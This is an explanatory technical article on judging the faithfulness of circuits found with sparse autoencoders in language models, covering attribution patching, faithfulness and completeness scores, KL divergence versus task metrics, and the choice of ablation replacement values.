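# Faithfulness of circuits found with sparse autoencoders

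## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and ablation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the computation inside a neural network produces its outputs. One of their main products is the circuit, a small part of that computation proposed as the explanation of one behaviour, such as a language model's choice of "are" over "is" after a plural noun. The parts of a circuit can be whole layers or single neurons. In a sparse-feature circuit, they are features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out. A circuit is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes. Researchers can't judge this by inspection, so they disable parts of the model and observe the output. The result depends on how they disable the parts and what they compare afterwards.

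### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The teachers", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Most current models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design in terms of the residual stream, a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) that the model keeps at each token position. It begins as a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block to it. The attention block adds a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies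 a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

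An MLP's neurons are the individual numbers that come out of its nonlinear function. Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but some respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who knows that this neuron is active still knows very little about what the model is doing with a sentence.

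The favoured explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spaced their directions like the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little overlap, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular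 ones grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues left open how far their findings on superposition carry over to real models, and superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so ordinary training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Neurons also look like a more workable unit for circuits than they did a few years ago. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits on a standard grammatical task. They read the neurons straight after the nonlinear function, where earlier comparisons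 had used the MLP's output, and scored each neuron's importance with a better method.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE tries to recover the feature directions from the activations. Given an activation vector x, it produces the decomposition

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1 in the same space as x. The number fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, its strength on this token, and it is zero for nearly all features. The vector b is the same for every input. The error term ε(x) is defined as the part of x that the other terms do not reconstruct, so the equation holds exactly for every SAE, including a bad one.

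The SAE itself is a small network with two halves. The encoder computes the feature activations: it subtracts a bias from x, multiplies by a matrix, adds a second bias and, in the version of Bricken and colleagues, sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by its direction and adds everything up, which gives the reconstruction x̂, the right-hand side of the equation without ε(x). Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

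loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which drives most activations to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of this kind, with 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, on about 2 billion tokens of text. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

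Both terms of the loss concern x and its reconstruction. Neither depends on what later layers do with x or rewards the SAE for finding the features that the model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of true structure as a separate question that good reconstruction does not settle. Newer designs mostly change how SAEs produce sparsity. The penalty above also shrinks activations that ought to stay large, so TopK SAEs drop it and keep a fixed number of features per input, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off. Researchers still have to test by experiment whether the features are faithful to the model's computation.

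### From features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, and trained separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. They then rewrote the model's computation so that each of these activations is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. The error term makes up the difference between the reconstruction and the original activation, so the model's predictions stay exactly the same. Every feature and every error term at each token position becomes a separate node in the computation graph, so an experimenter can alter each one individually. A feature node is a single number, while an error node is a vector with no interpretation attached.

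Their test case was subject–verb agreement. Each example is a pair of inputs that differ in the grammatical number of the subject, and the model has to continue with the right form of the verb. The task comes in four variants:

| Structure | Clean input | Patched input | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
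| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

The third variant is harder than the first because the noun closest to the missing verb, "managers", is plural, so the model has to retain the information that the subject, "athlete", is singular.

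The simplest pair is enough to follow the method through. Let the clean input be "The teacher" and the patched input "The teachers". The behaviour has to become a single number, the task metric, and here it is

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

which is negative when the model prefers "is" and positive when it prefers "are". Suppose, with invented figures, that m is −3 on the clean input and +3 on the patched one.

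Take one node, say a feature that is active on plural nouns, with activation 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers". Its indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the clean input with this one node forced to its patched value:

IE = m(clean input, node set to its patched value) − m(clean input)

If setting the feature to 4 while the model processes "The teacher" raises m from −3 to −1, the feature's indirect effect is 2. A feature for singular nouns would also have a positive indirect effect, since patching switches it off, which moves the model towards "are". A feature for words about schools has the same activation in both sentences, so patching it changes nothing and its indirect effect is zero, however much the model relies on it for other predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that every such experiment finds only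 the components that handle the difference between the two prompts.

Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, which is out of the question for many thousands of features. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut from elementary calculus. Compute the gradient of m with respect to the node, that is, how fast m changes as the node's value starts to change, and multiply by the distance the node would travel:

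IE ≈ (gradient at the clean value) × (patched value − clean value)

Two forward runs and one backward run give these quantities for all nodes at once. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times. But the method assumes that m responds linearly. If the gradient at the clean value in the example is 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, well below the true value of 2.

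A gradient taken at a single point can miss an input's effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Between inputs 0 and 2 the output changes by 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the input no effect. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs and multiplies it by the distance between them. Here that gives ½ × 2 = 1, the correct change. Marks and colleagues sample the gradient at ten points between the patched and the clean value of each node. They compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally good, but its estimates were too low in the first MLP layer and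 the early residual stream. Integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates there, and they used it for their circuits.

Last, they select nodes by averaging each one's estimated effect over many sentence pairs and keeping those whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They score the connections between nodes in a similar way. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, a threshold of 0.1 left 86 nodes, few enough to inspect by hand. Some features detect the number of the main subject and directly promote matching verb forms. Others mark the boundary of the relative clause and help move the number information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

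Scoring nodes one at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If either of two parallel features is enough to produce an output, altering only one doesn't change the output, and both can score below the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, and note that real models contain backup components that become active only when the usual ones fail.

### Testing a circuit by ablation

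A ranking of nodes is a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter. Researchers test it with ablation, which replaces a node's activation with a value that carries less information, or none, about the current input. The replacement can be zero, the node's average over a dataset, or its value on another input.

The basic test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. The experimenter runs the model on "The teacher" and replaces every feature and error term outside the circuit with, for instance, its average over singular and plural examples. The nodes inside the circuit are still computed from the input and the ablated parts around them. With every node ablated, the model has no information about whether the subject was singular, and m might be near 0. If keeping the circuit brings m back to −2.4, compared with −3 for the intact model, the circuit preserves most of the preference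 for "is". The faithfulness score rescales m so that the intact model gets 1 and the fully ablated model gets 0.

Researchers usually also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. If the model still scores "is" higher by the same margin, some other part of it can produce that result, and the circuit is at best incomplete. This test can reveal parallel features that can be missed when nodes are scored one at a time.

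In tests of this kind, matching the intact model's distribution can mean two things. Output match is agreement between the circuit's and the model's whole probability distributions over next tokens. It is stricter than the task metric m, which depends on only two tokens and can be right even when the probabilities of all the others drift. Activation match means that activations during the test resemble those the model has on ordinary inputs. Either kind of match can occur without the other. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstruction. They found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution, and that high behavioural accuracy did not prevent this.

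## Matching a task score and matching the output distribution

The scores from both ablation tests, keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit, depend on the task metric m. This metric measures only a small part of the output, so a circuit can score perfectly even if its predictions differ greatly from the model's.

### The faithfulness and complement scores

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness score of a circuit C as

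faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each term is the task metric averaged over a dataset. For m(M), the whole model M runs normally. For m(C), every node outside the circuit takes its mean value over the dataset. For m(∅), the circuit is empty, so every node takes its mean value. A fully ablated model has no information about the particular sentence, but it may still give verbs a higher probability than other words, or "is" a higher probability than "are". Subtracting m(∅) stops the circuit from getting credit for this. In the earlier example, m was −3 for the intact model, about 0 for the fully ablated one and −2.4 for the circuit, so the score is −2.4 / −3 = 0.8.

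The complement score uses the same formula with M∖C, the model minus the circuit, in place of C:

complement = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m falls to −0.3 when the circuit is ablated, the complement score is 0.1. The ideal is 0.

Arora and colleagues still used both formulas in 2026, on the same agreement tasks, with the difference between two logits as the metric m. This equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. On a dataset that mixes singular and plural subjects, m has to be the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's. Otherwise, values of −3 on one half of the dataset and +3 on the other would average to 0, making the denominator 0.

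Both scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Models contain components that make the wrong answer more likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can give the correct answer a larger margin than the full model does and score above 1. A circuit that makes the wrong verb more likely than the correct one scores below 0.

Both papers call the complement score completeness, but an incomplete circuit can get a perfect score. Suppose node A feeds node B and B feeds the output. Ablating a circuit that consists of A alone destroys the answer, so its complement score is a perfect 0 even though the circuit is missing B. Its faithfulness score is also 0, because A can't produce the answer without B. If instead two parallel nodes are each sufficient for the answer, a circuit containing only one of them scores 1 on both measures, because the other node still produces the answer when the circuit is ablated.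 A low complement score therefore means that the circuit contains something the model can't do without, while the faithfulness score tests whether it contains everything needed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small continues a sentence about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). On average, the model's logit for the right name is 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output.

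"Interpretability in the Wild" calls a circuit C faithful to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the average logit difference. For the paper's circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Unlike Marks and colleagues' formula, this definition has no term for the empty circuit, so the 87% isn't strictly on the same scale as their scores.

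Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name mover heads at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight other heads that don't normally do this job had taken it over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. A circuit can be faithful without these backup heads, since they aren't needed while the name movers work, but it will then give the wrong prediction for what happens when the name movers fail.

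Completeness was their answer to this. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In words, remove the same nodes from the circuit and from the model, and the two should get worse together. If the circuit lacks the backup heads, removing the name movers ruins the circuit while the model carries on almost as before. Setting K to the entire circuit compares the empty circuit with M∖C, which is what the complement score does. The complement score is thus one of a huge number of comparisons that the original criterion requires. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search for bad cases found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. By the strict definition,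 the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete.

They also built a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation. Knocking out random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was worse, though the greedy search found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

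Their third criterion, minimality, guards against padding, since the whole model is trivially faithful and complete. For each node v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy: removing one name mover may change little until the others are gone. Every node in the IOI circuit passed, but some only just, with an effect of about 1% of the model's logit difference. Minimality in this sense doesn't make a circuit the smallest possible one, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically make no such claim. For feature circuits, Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues instead plot both scores against the number of nodes and look for good scores at small sizes.

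### The 86-node circuit

Marks and colleagues used a high threshold to keep their circuit for agreement across a relative clause small. The circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness score of 0.21. They also report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance, but that statement is about the agreement tasks as a group and describes this circuit poorly.

A score of 0.21 means that the 86 nodes recover about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb when everything else is set to its mean. The remaining nodes don't necessarily account for the other four fifths, because the score isn't additive. If a mechanism needs several steps in sequence, a circuit missing one of them scores 0 even if the rest are correct. The circuit could therefore be most of the mechanism with something essential left out, or a minor contributor. Marks and colleagues' complement scores support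 a reading between these two, since ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits was enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task. The labelled features are real and important parts of how Pythia-70M handles agreement, but the explanation built from them (detect the subject's number, carry it past the clause, promote the matching verb) is incomplete, because most of the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is left intact.

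The 0.21 also excludes the earliest layers, because Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness from layer 2 onward. Early nodes mostly respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences used for scoring don't necessarily contain the words from which the circuit was built. A feature that recognises "athlete" is no use in a sentence about secretaries, and counting its absence as a failure would measure vocabulary more than grammar. The choice is sensible, but it means the score tests only how the model uses information about grammatical number once the early layers have extracted it, and not the circuit's account of the extraction.

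### The same preference with a different output

A high score can be misleading too. Suppose that after "The teacher" the model and a circuit give these probabilities:

| | is | are | was | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Circuit | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The model and the circuit both make "is" six times as likely as "are", so m = log(1/6) ≈ −1.79 for both and the faithfulness score is exactly 1. But the model almost always continues with one of the three verbs, while the circuit does so one time in ten.

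KL divergence picks this up. For each token t, take the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the circuit's, and average these logs using the model's probabilities as weights:

KL(M‖C) = Σₜ P_M(t) log(P_M(t) / P_C(t))

The four terms are 0.6 × log 10 = 1.38, 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23, 0.2 × log 6.67 = 0.38 and 0.1 × log 0.11 = −0.22, which add up to about 1.77 nats. Since e^1.77 is about 6, a token drawn from the model's distribution is typically about six times less likely under the circuit. Splitting "all other tokens" into individual words could only raise the sum.

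The example is invented, but a circuit can also match the model's score on a real metric while its output distribution differs just as much. On IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% and the wrong name far less, so close to half of the probability goes to tokens that the logit difference doesn't involve.

### Errors that cancel

The score also averages m over prompts before dividing, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose that on each of two prompts, m is −3 for the intact model and 0 for the fully ablated one. A circuit that gives 0 on the first prompt and −6 on the second averages −3 and gets a perfect score of 1, even though it has lost the behaviour completely on the first prompt and doubled it on the second.

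Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a milder version of this in the IOI circuit. For each prompt, they computed the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered. The middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also systematically higher when the right name came second in the sentence rather than first. They concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many single prompts, and they urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

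Name order also matters in newer work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for IOI circuits in GPT-2 that an automated method extracted from one type of sentence. Each circuit was scored on several types. A circuit extracted from sentences with the right name first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the right name second. Another, extracted from sentences with three people, scored −0.85 on those sentences and −0.03 on sentences with two. Both circuits are bad, but a pooled average would make them look only weak and hide that they reverse the model's preference on some sentences.

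Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt with a tiny denominator can dominate the average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 5 / 4.1, or 122%, while the average of the ratios is (100% + 1,000%) / 2, or 550%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's percentages were substantially higher with the average of ratios than with the ratio of averages. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both use the ratio of averages, which is more stable but allows errors to cancel. A safer measure is the absolute gap between the circuit's metric and the model's on each prompt, averaged over prompts and then divided by the model's average metric. In the example with 0 and −6, this error is 100%, which describes the circuit fairly.

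The baseline can change a score just as much. If m is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness score is 0.75 when m(∅), the value for the fully ablated model, is 0. The score is 0.5 when m(∅) is 2 and 0.83 when m(∅) is −2. The circuit's output is the same in all three cases. Since m(∅) depends on the value researchers substitute for the ablated nodes, the score does too.

### KL divergence, accuracy and the task metric

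*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made KL divergence a standard measure for circuits. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if this raises the average KL(M‖C) over the dataset by less than a threshold.

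Conmy and colleagues first tried the logit difference. An algorithm that maximizes it will overshoot the intact model's value. In one run on IOI, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the intact model's average is about 3.56. Aiming for the model's own value was also unstable, because once the circuit has overshot, the algorithm starts to remove components that it would otherwise keep. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative and reaches 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the circuit can't overshoot and errors on different prompts can't cancel. It also works for any next-token prediction without a choice of right and wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues called it "the least flawed" of the metrics they tried, although the task's own metric worked better for completing Python documentation.

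Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead recommended logit difference, partly because it can detect components that hurt performance. They compared it with probability and KL divergence for patching one component at a time. When they corrupted IOI prompts by swapping names, logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two attention heads known to push against the right answer, while probability detected only one. ACDC, by contrast, missed both heads when it optimised logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

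The two recommendations can be reconciled, because a metric that is good for inspecting components can be a bad target for optimisation. When a researcher patches a single component, the sign of the change in logit difference distinguishes components that help from those that hurt. But an algorithm that searches for a circuit with a high logit difference tends to drop the components that hurt, and the resulting circuit no longer behaves like the model.

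Accuracy, the crudest of the common measures, is the share of prompts on which the circuit picks the right answer, regardless of how strongly it favors that answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue for logit difference over accuracy as a measure of how well a patch works. On IOI the average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. An intervention that removes 80% of that difference still leaves the right name twice as likely, so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy is appropriate when the question is whether the circuit gets the answer right, as in the copying task that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used to compare 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. But it is no less sensitive to the test procedure than the other measures. The circuits' accuracies were up to 85 percentage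 points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of a selected component than when it kept only the connections the algorithm had chosen.

The measures give conflicting results even on tiny examples. In the table below, the first row is the circuit that moves probability to other tokens. The second is the pair of prompts with metrics of 0 and −6, assuming the two verbs share all the probability. In the third, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.02 and "are" 0.002, while the circuit gives each of them 0.011 and matches the model on every other token. In all three rows, the fully ablated model gives the two verbs equal probability.

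| Invented case | Faithfulness score | Picks "is" over "are" | KL divergence (nats) | Per-prompt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moves to other tokens | 1 | yes | 1.77 | 0% |
| Metrics of 0 and −6 | 1 | one tie, one yes | 0.30 on average | 100% |
| Rare verbs, preference lost | 0 | tie | 0.009 | 100% |

In the third case, the KL divergence is close to zero even though the circuit has lost all information about agreement, because the model seldom produces either verb at that point. This is plausible, since a sentence that begins "The teacher" can continue in many ways. KL divergence also lacks a natural scale, so a figure such as 0.3 nats can't be judged good or bad without knowing how far the fully ablated model is from the intact one. Errors can't cancel in an average of KL divergences, but the average can still hide a very bad result on one prompt if the circuit does well on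 a hundred others.

### Explaining one behaviour or the whole distribution

There is a good case that a circuit for subject–verb agreement should not have to reproduce the whole output distribution. After "The teacher", the model also has to decide whether "said", "who" or a comma comes next, and those decisions draw on knowledge of teachers, style and the surrounding text. A circuit that matched the whole distribution would need the components for all these decisions. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence, but they still advise researchers to choose one clearly defined behaviour, because the resulting circuit is easier to interpret than a mixture of circuits for a vague one. They consider it intractable for now to reverse-engineer a language model's behaviour on all its inputs. The contrastive prompts also narrow the behaviour being studied. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ in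 little besides number, so comparing them mainly tests how the model handles number. On this view, a large KL divergence mostly reflects behaviour the researcher chose not to study.

The narrow metric supports only a narrow claim, but people tend to state the broad one. A circuit with a perfect score on m explains why the model prefers "is" to "are". It may not explain why the model says "is", which also requires ruling out every other token. A circuit that puts 90% of its probability on other tokens doesn't do this. Such a result is more suspicious under mean ablation, which is supposed to preserve whatever the prompts have in common, including the fact that a verb is a likely continuation. If the circuit's output has moved away from verbs, either the ablation has damaged something it was meant to preserve or the circuit lacks a part that the behaviour needs, and the task metric can't detect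 either problem.

The reply seems only partly right to me, because the rare-verb case shows that matching the distribution can't replace the task metric either. The choice of metric should depend on the claim. If the claim is about a contrast between two answers, and the prompts hold the rest fixed, a logit difference with per-prompt errors is enough. If the claim is that the circuit could stand in for the model, or if an algorithm selects the circuit by optimising the metric, KL divergence is the better test.

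Some metrics fall between a narrow task score and a comparison of the full output distribution. Conmy and colleagues describe earlier work on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the metric is the total probability of two-digit endings above 17 minus the total for the rest. For agreement, one can also split the KL divergence itself. In the example with 1.77 nats, about 1.76 come from the division of probability between the three verbs and all other tokens, and only 0.01 from the choice among the verbs. The circuit therefore explains well which verb the model chooses, but very poorly why it produces a verb at all. This difference can't be seen from the score of 1 or the total of 1.77.

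## What to put in place of an ablated feature

A model can't run with a node missing, because later layers need a number from it. An ablation can remove the node's information about the current input or replace it with false information, depending on which number the experimenter supplies.

### Six replacement values

In the table, a(x) is a node's activation on input x.

| Ablation | Value in place of a(x) | What would the model do if the node... |
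|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | added nothing? |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over a reference dataset | added the same average amount on every input? |
| Position-specific mean | the average of a(x′) at the same token position | depended on the position but not on the words? |
| Resample | a(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | processed an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(x′) for an input x′ matched to x | processed the same sentence with one detail changed? |
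| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest average loss | added whichever fixed amount does the least damage? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total when the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Counterfactual ablation is only partial. If the model runs on "The teacher" and a node takes its value from "The teachers", the node still carries the information that the sentence is about teachers. This is deliberate, because the aim is to change only the subject's number. But every prompt then needs a matched prompt, and many behaviours have no obvious match. Names vary between papers. Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for values from a matched prompt, which the table lists as counterfactual.

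Marks and colleagues use three of the six replacements. To estimate indirect effects, they use counterfactual values when they have sentence pairs and zero when they have only single inputs. To compute faithfulness scores, they use position-specific means. They therefore selected the 86-node agreement circuit with one kind of replacement and scored it with another.

Position-specific means can fail when prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation and the ablation removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

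### The argument for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) makes the best-known argument for resampling. When people call part of a model unimportant, they usually mean that the value its activation takes on a particular input makes no difference to the behaviour, though the model may still need the activation to have its normal range and variation. Drawing the value from a random other input tests exactly this, because it keeps the activation's distribution and breaks only the link to the current input. Substituting an enormous number would test the stronger claim that the model never uses the activation at all, but nobody claims this, and the substitution would wreck almost any model.

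Causal scrubbing, the method built on this argument, also tests what the nodes inside a circuit represent. Suppose the hypothesis is that a node represents only whether the subject is plural. Its activation on "The teachers" should then be interchangeable with its activation on "The parents", so the method swaps them. It works backwards from the output. For each node in the circuit, it draws a new input that agrees with the original on the property the node supposedly represents, then repeats the procedure for the nodes that feed into it. Nodes outside the circuit get values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss should barely change.

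This is much stricter than an ordinary faithfulness test, but it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller et al. point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The faithfulness scores used by Marks et al. and Arora et al. test only which nodes belong in the circuit.

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives examples of how zero and mean ablation can mislead. In one, a model predicts a number, and its prediction happens to rise when an irrelevant module is fixed at its mean, a value the module never takes in training. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, but seems to improve the model on data where it usually guesses too low.

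In another example, a model normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but training with dropout has made it use M3 whenever M2 is off. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so performance holds and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 gives the model wrong information without activating M3, and performance drops. Redwood Research counts this in favour of resampling, since the model does normally use M2. But zeroing also correctly shows that the model can work without M2.

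### The argument for a fitted constant

Li and Janson object that resampling mixes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by making the model treat the input as a different one or by putting the model in a state that no input produces. In their example, a classifier relies on one node to tell two inputs apart and always gives one label a probability of 1. Without the node's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the node instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

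Miller and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia 2.8B on a task where the model identifies whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Accuracy was about 33%, the level of random guessing, when the whole model was mean-ablated, and 0% when its activations were replaced with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Both ablations removed all information about the original athlete, so the gap comes entirely from the false information added by the second.

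Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces a(x) with the constant

a* = argmin over a of the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)),

where M(x; a) is the model's output with the node fixed at a, M(x) is the normal output, and L is a loss, which for Li and Janson is the KL divergence. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. No other total ablation can give a lower average loss, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss with the node fixed at a. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is an average of g over the possible values of a, which can't be lower than the smallest value of g.

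The inequality is a theorem, but it does not give the size of the gap. Li and Janson measured the gap by ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. They also tested circuits of 1,000 edges (connections between components), ablating all other edges. The best circuits under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. These results suggest that the replacement itself causes much of the loss measured by the older methods.

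Another argument for optimal ablation uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under the other ablations, an algorithm can find smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% lower loss, so the hand-made circuit looks close to the best possible. This evidence is weaker because it depends on the hand-made circuit being right, which Wang and colleagues' own greedy search gave reasons to doubt.

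One weakness of a fitted constant is that it can contain a lot of information about the task, even though it contains none about the particular input. If the correct verb were "is" in every prompt, fitted constants could make the model output "is" with no circuit at all. A dataset with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects prevents this, but the constants can still supply whatever the prompts have in common. Means also supply this shared information, but they aren't tuned to produce the correct output.

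### Sparse features

If a feature f is 8 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, a value the feature never takes. A later unit computes ReLU(f − 2), which is f − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the intact model, the unit outputs 6 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its average output is 0.3.

| Replacement for f | Unit's average output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
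| Zero | 0 | 1.80 |
| Mean, 0.4 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Value on a random other token | 0.3 | 3.42 |
| Optimal constant, 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.71 |

Zero and mean ablation have the same effect because the mean, 0.4, is below the unit's threshold. Resampling gets the average output right, since the feature still fires on 5% of tokens, but it nearly always fires on the wrong ones, so the error is almost twice that of zero or mean ablation. The best constant under squared error is 2.3, which makes the unit output 0.3 every time. This gives the lowest error of the four methods, but 2.3, like 0.4, is not a value the feature actually takes.

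If the later unit were linear, say 2f, replacing f with its mean of 0.4 would preserve the unit's average output of 0.8, while replacing it with zero would not. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model is linear in the node and the loss is squared distance. This result doesn't hold when there are thresholds, which sparse features depend on. JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold in the encoder itself, so a feature with a threshold of 1 cannot have an activation of 0.4 on any input.

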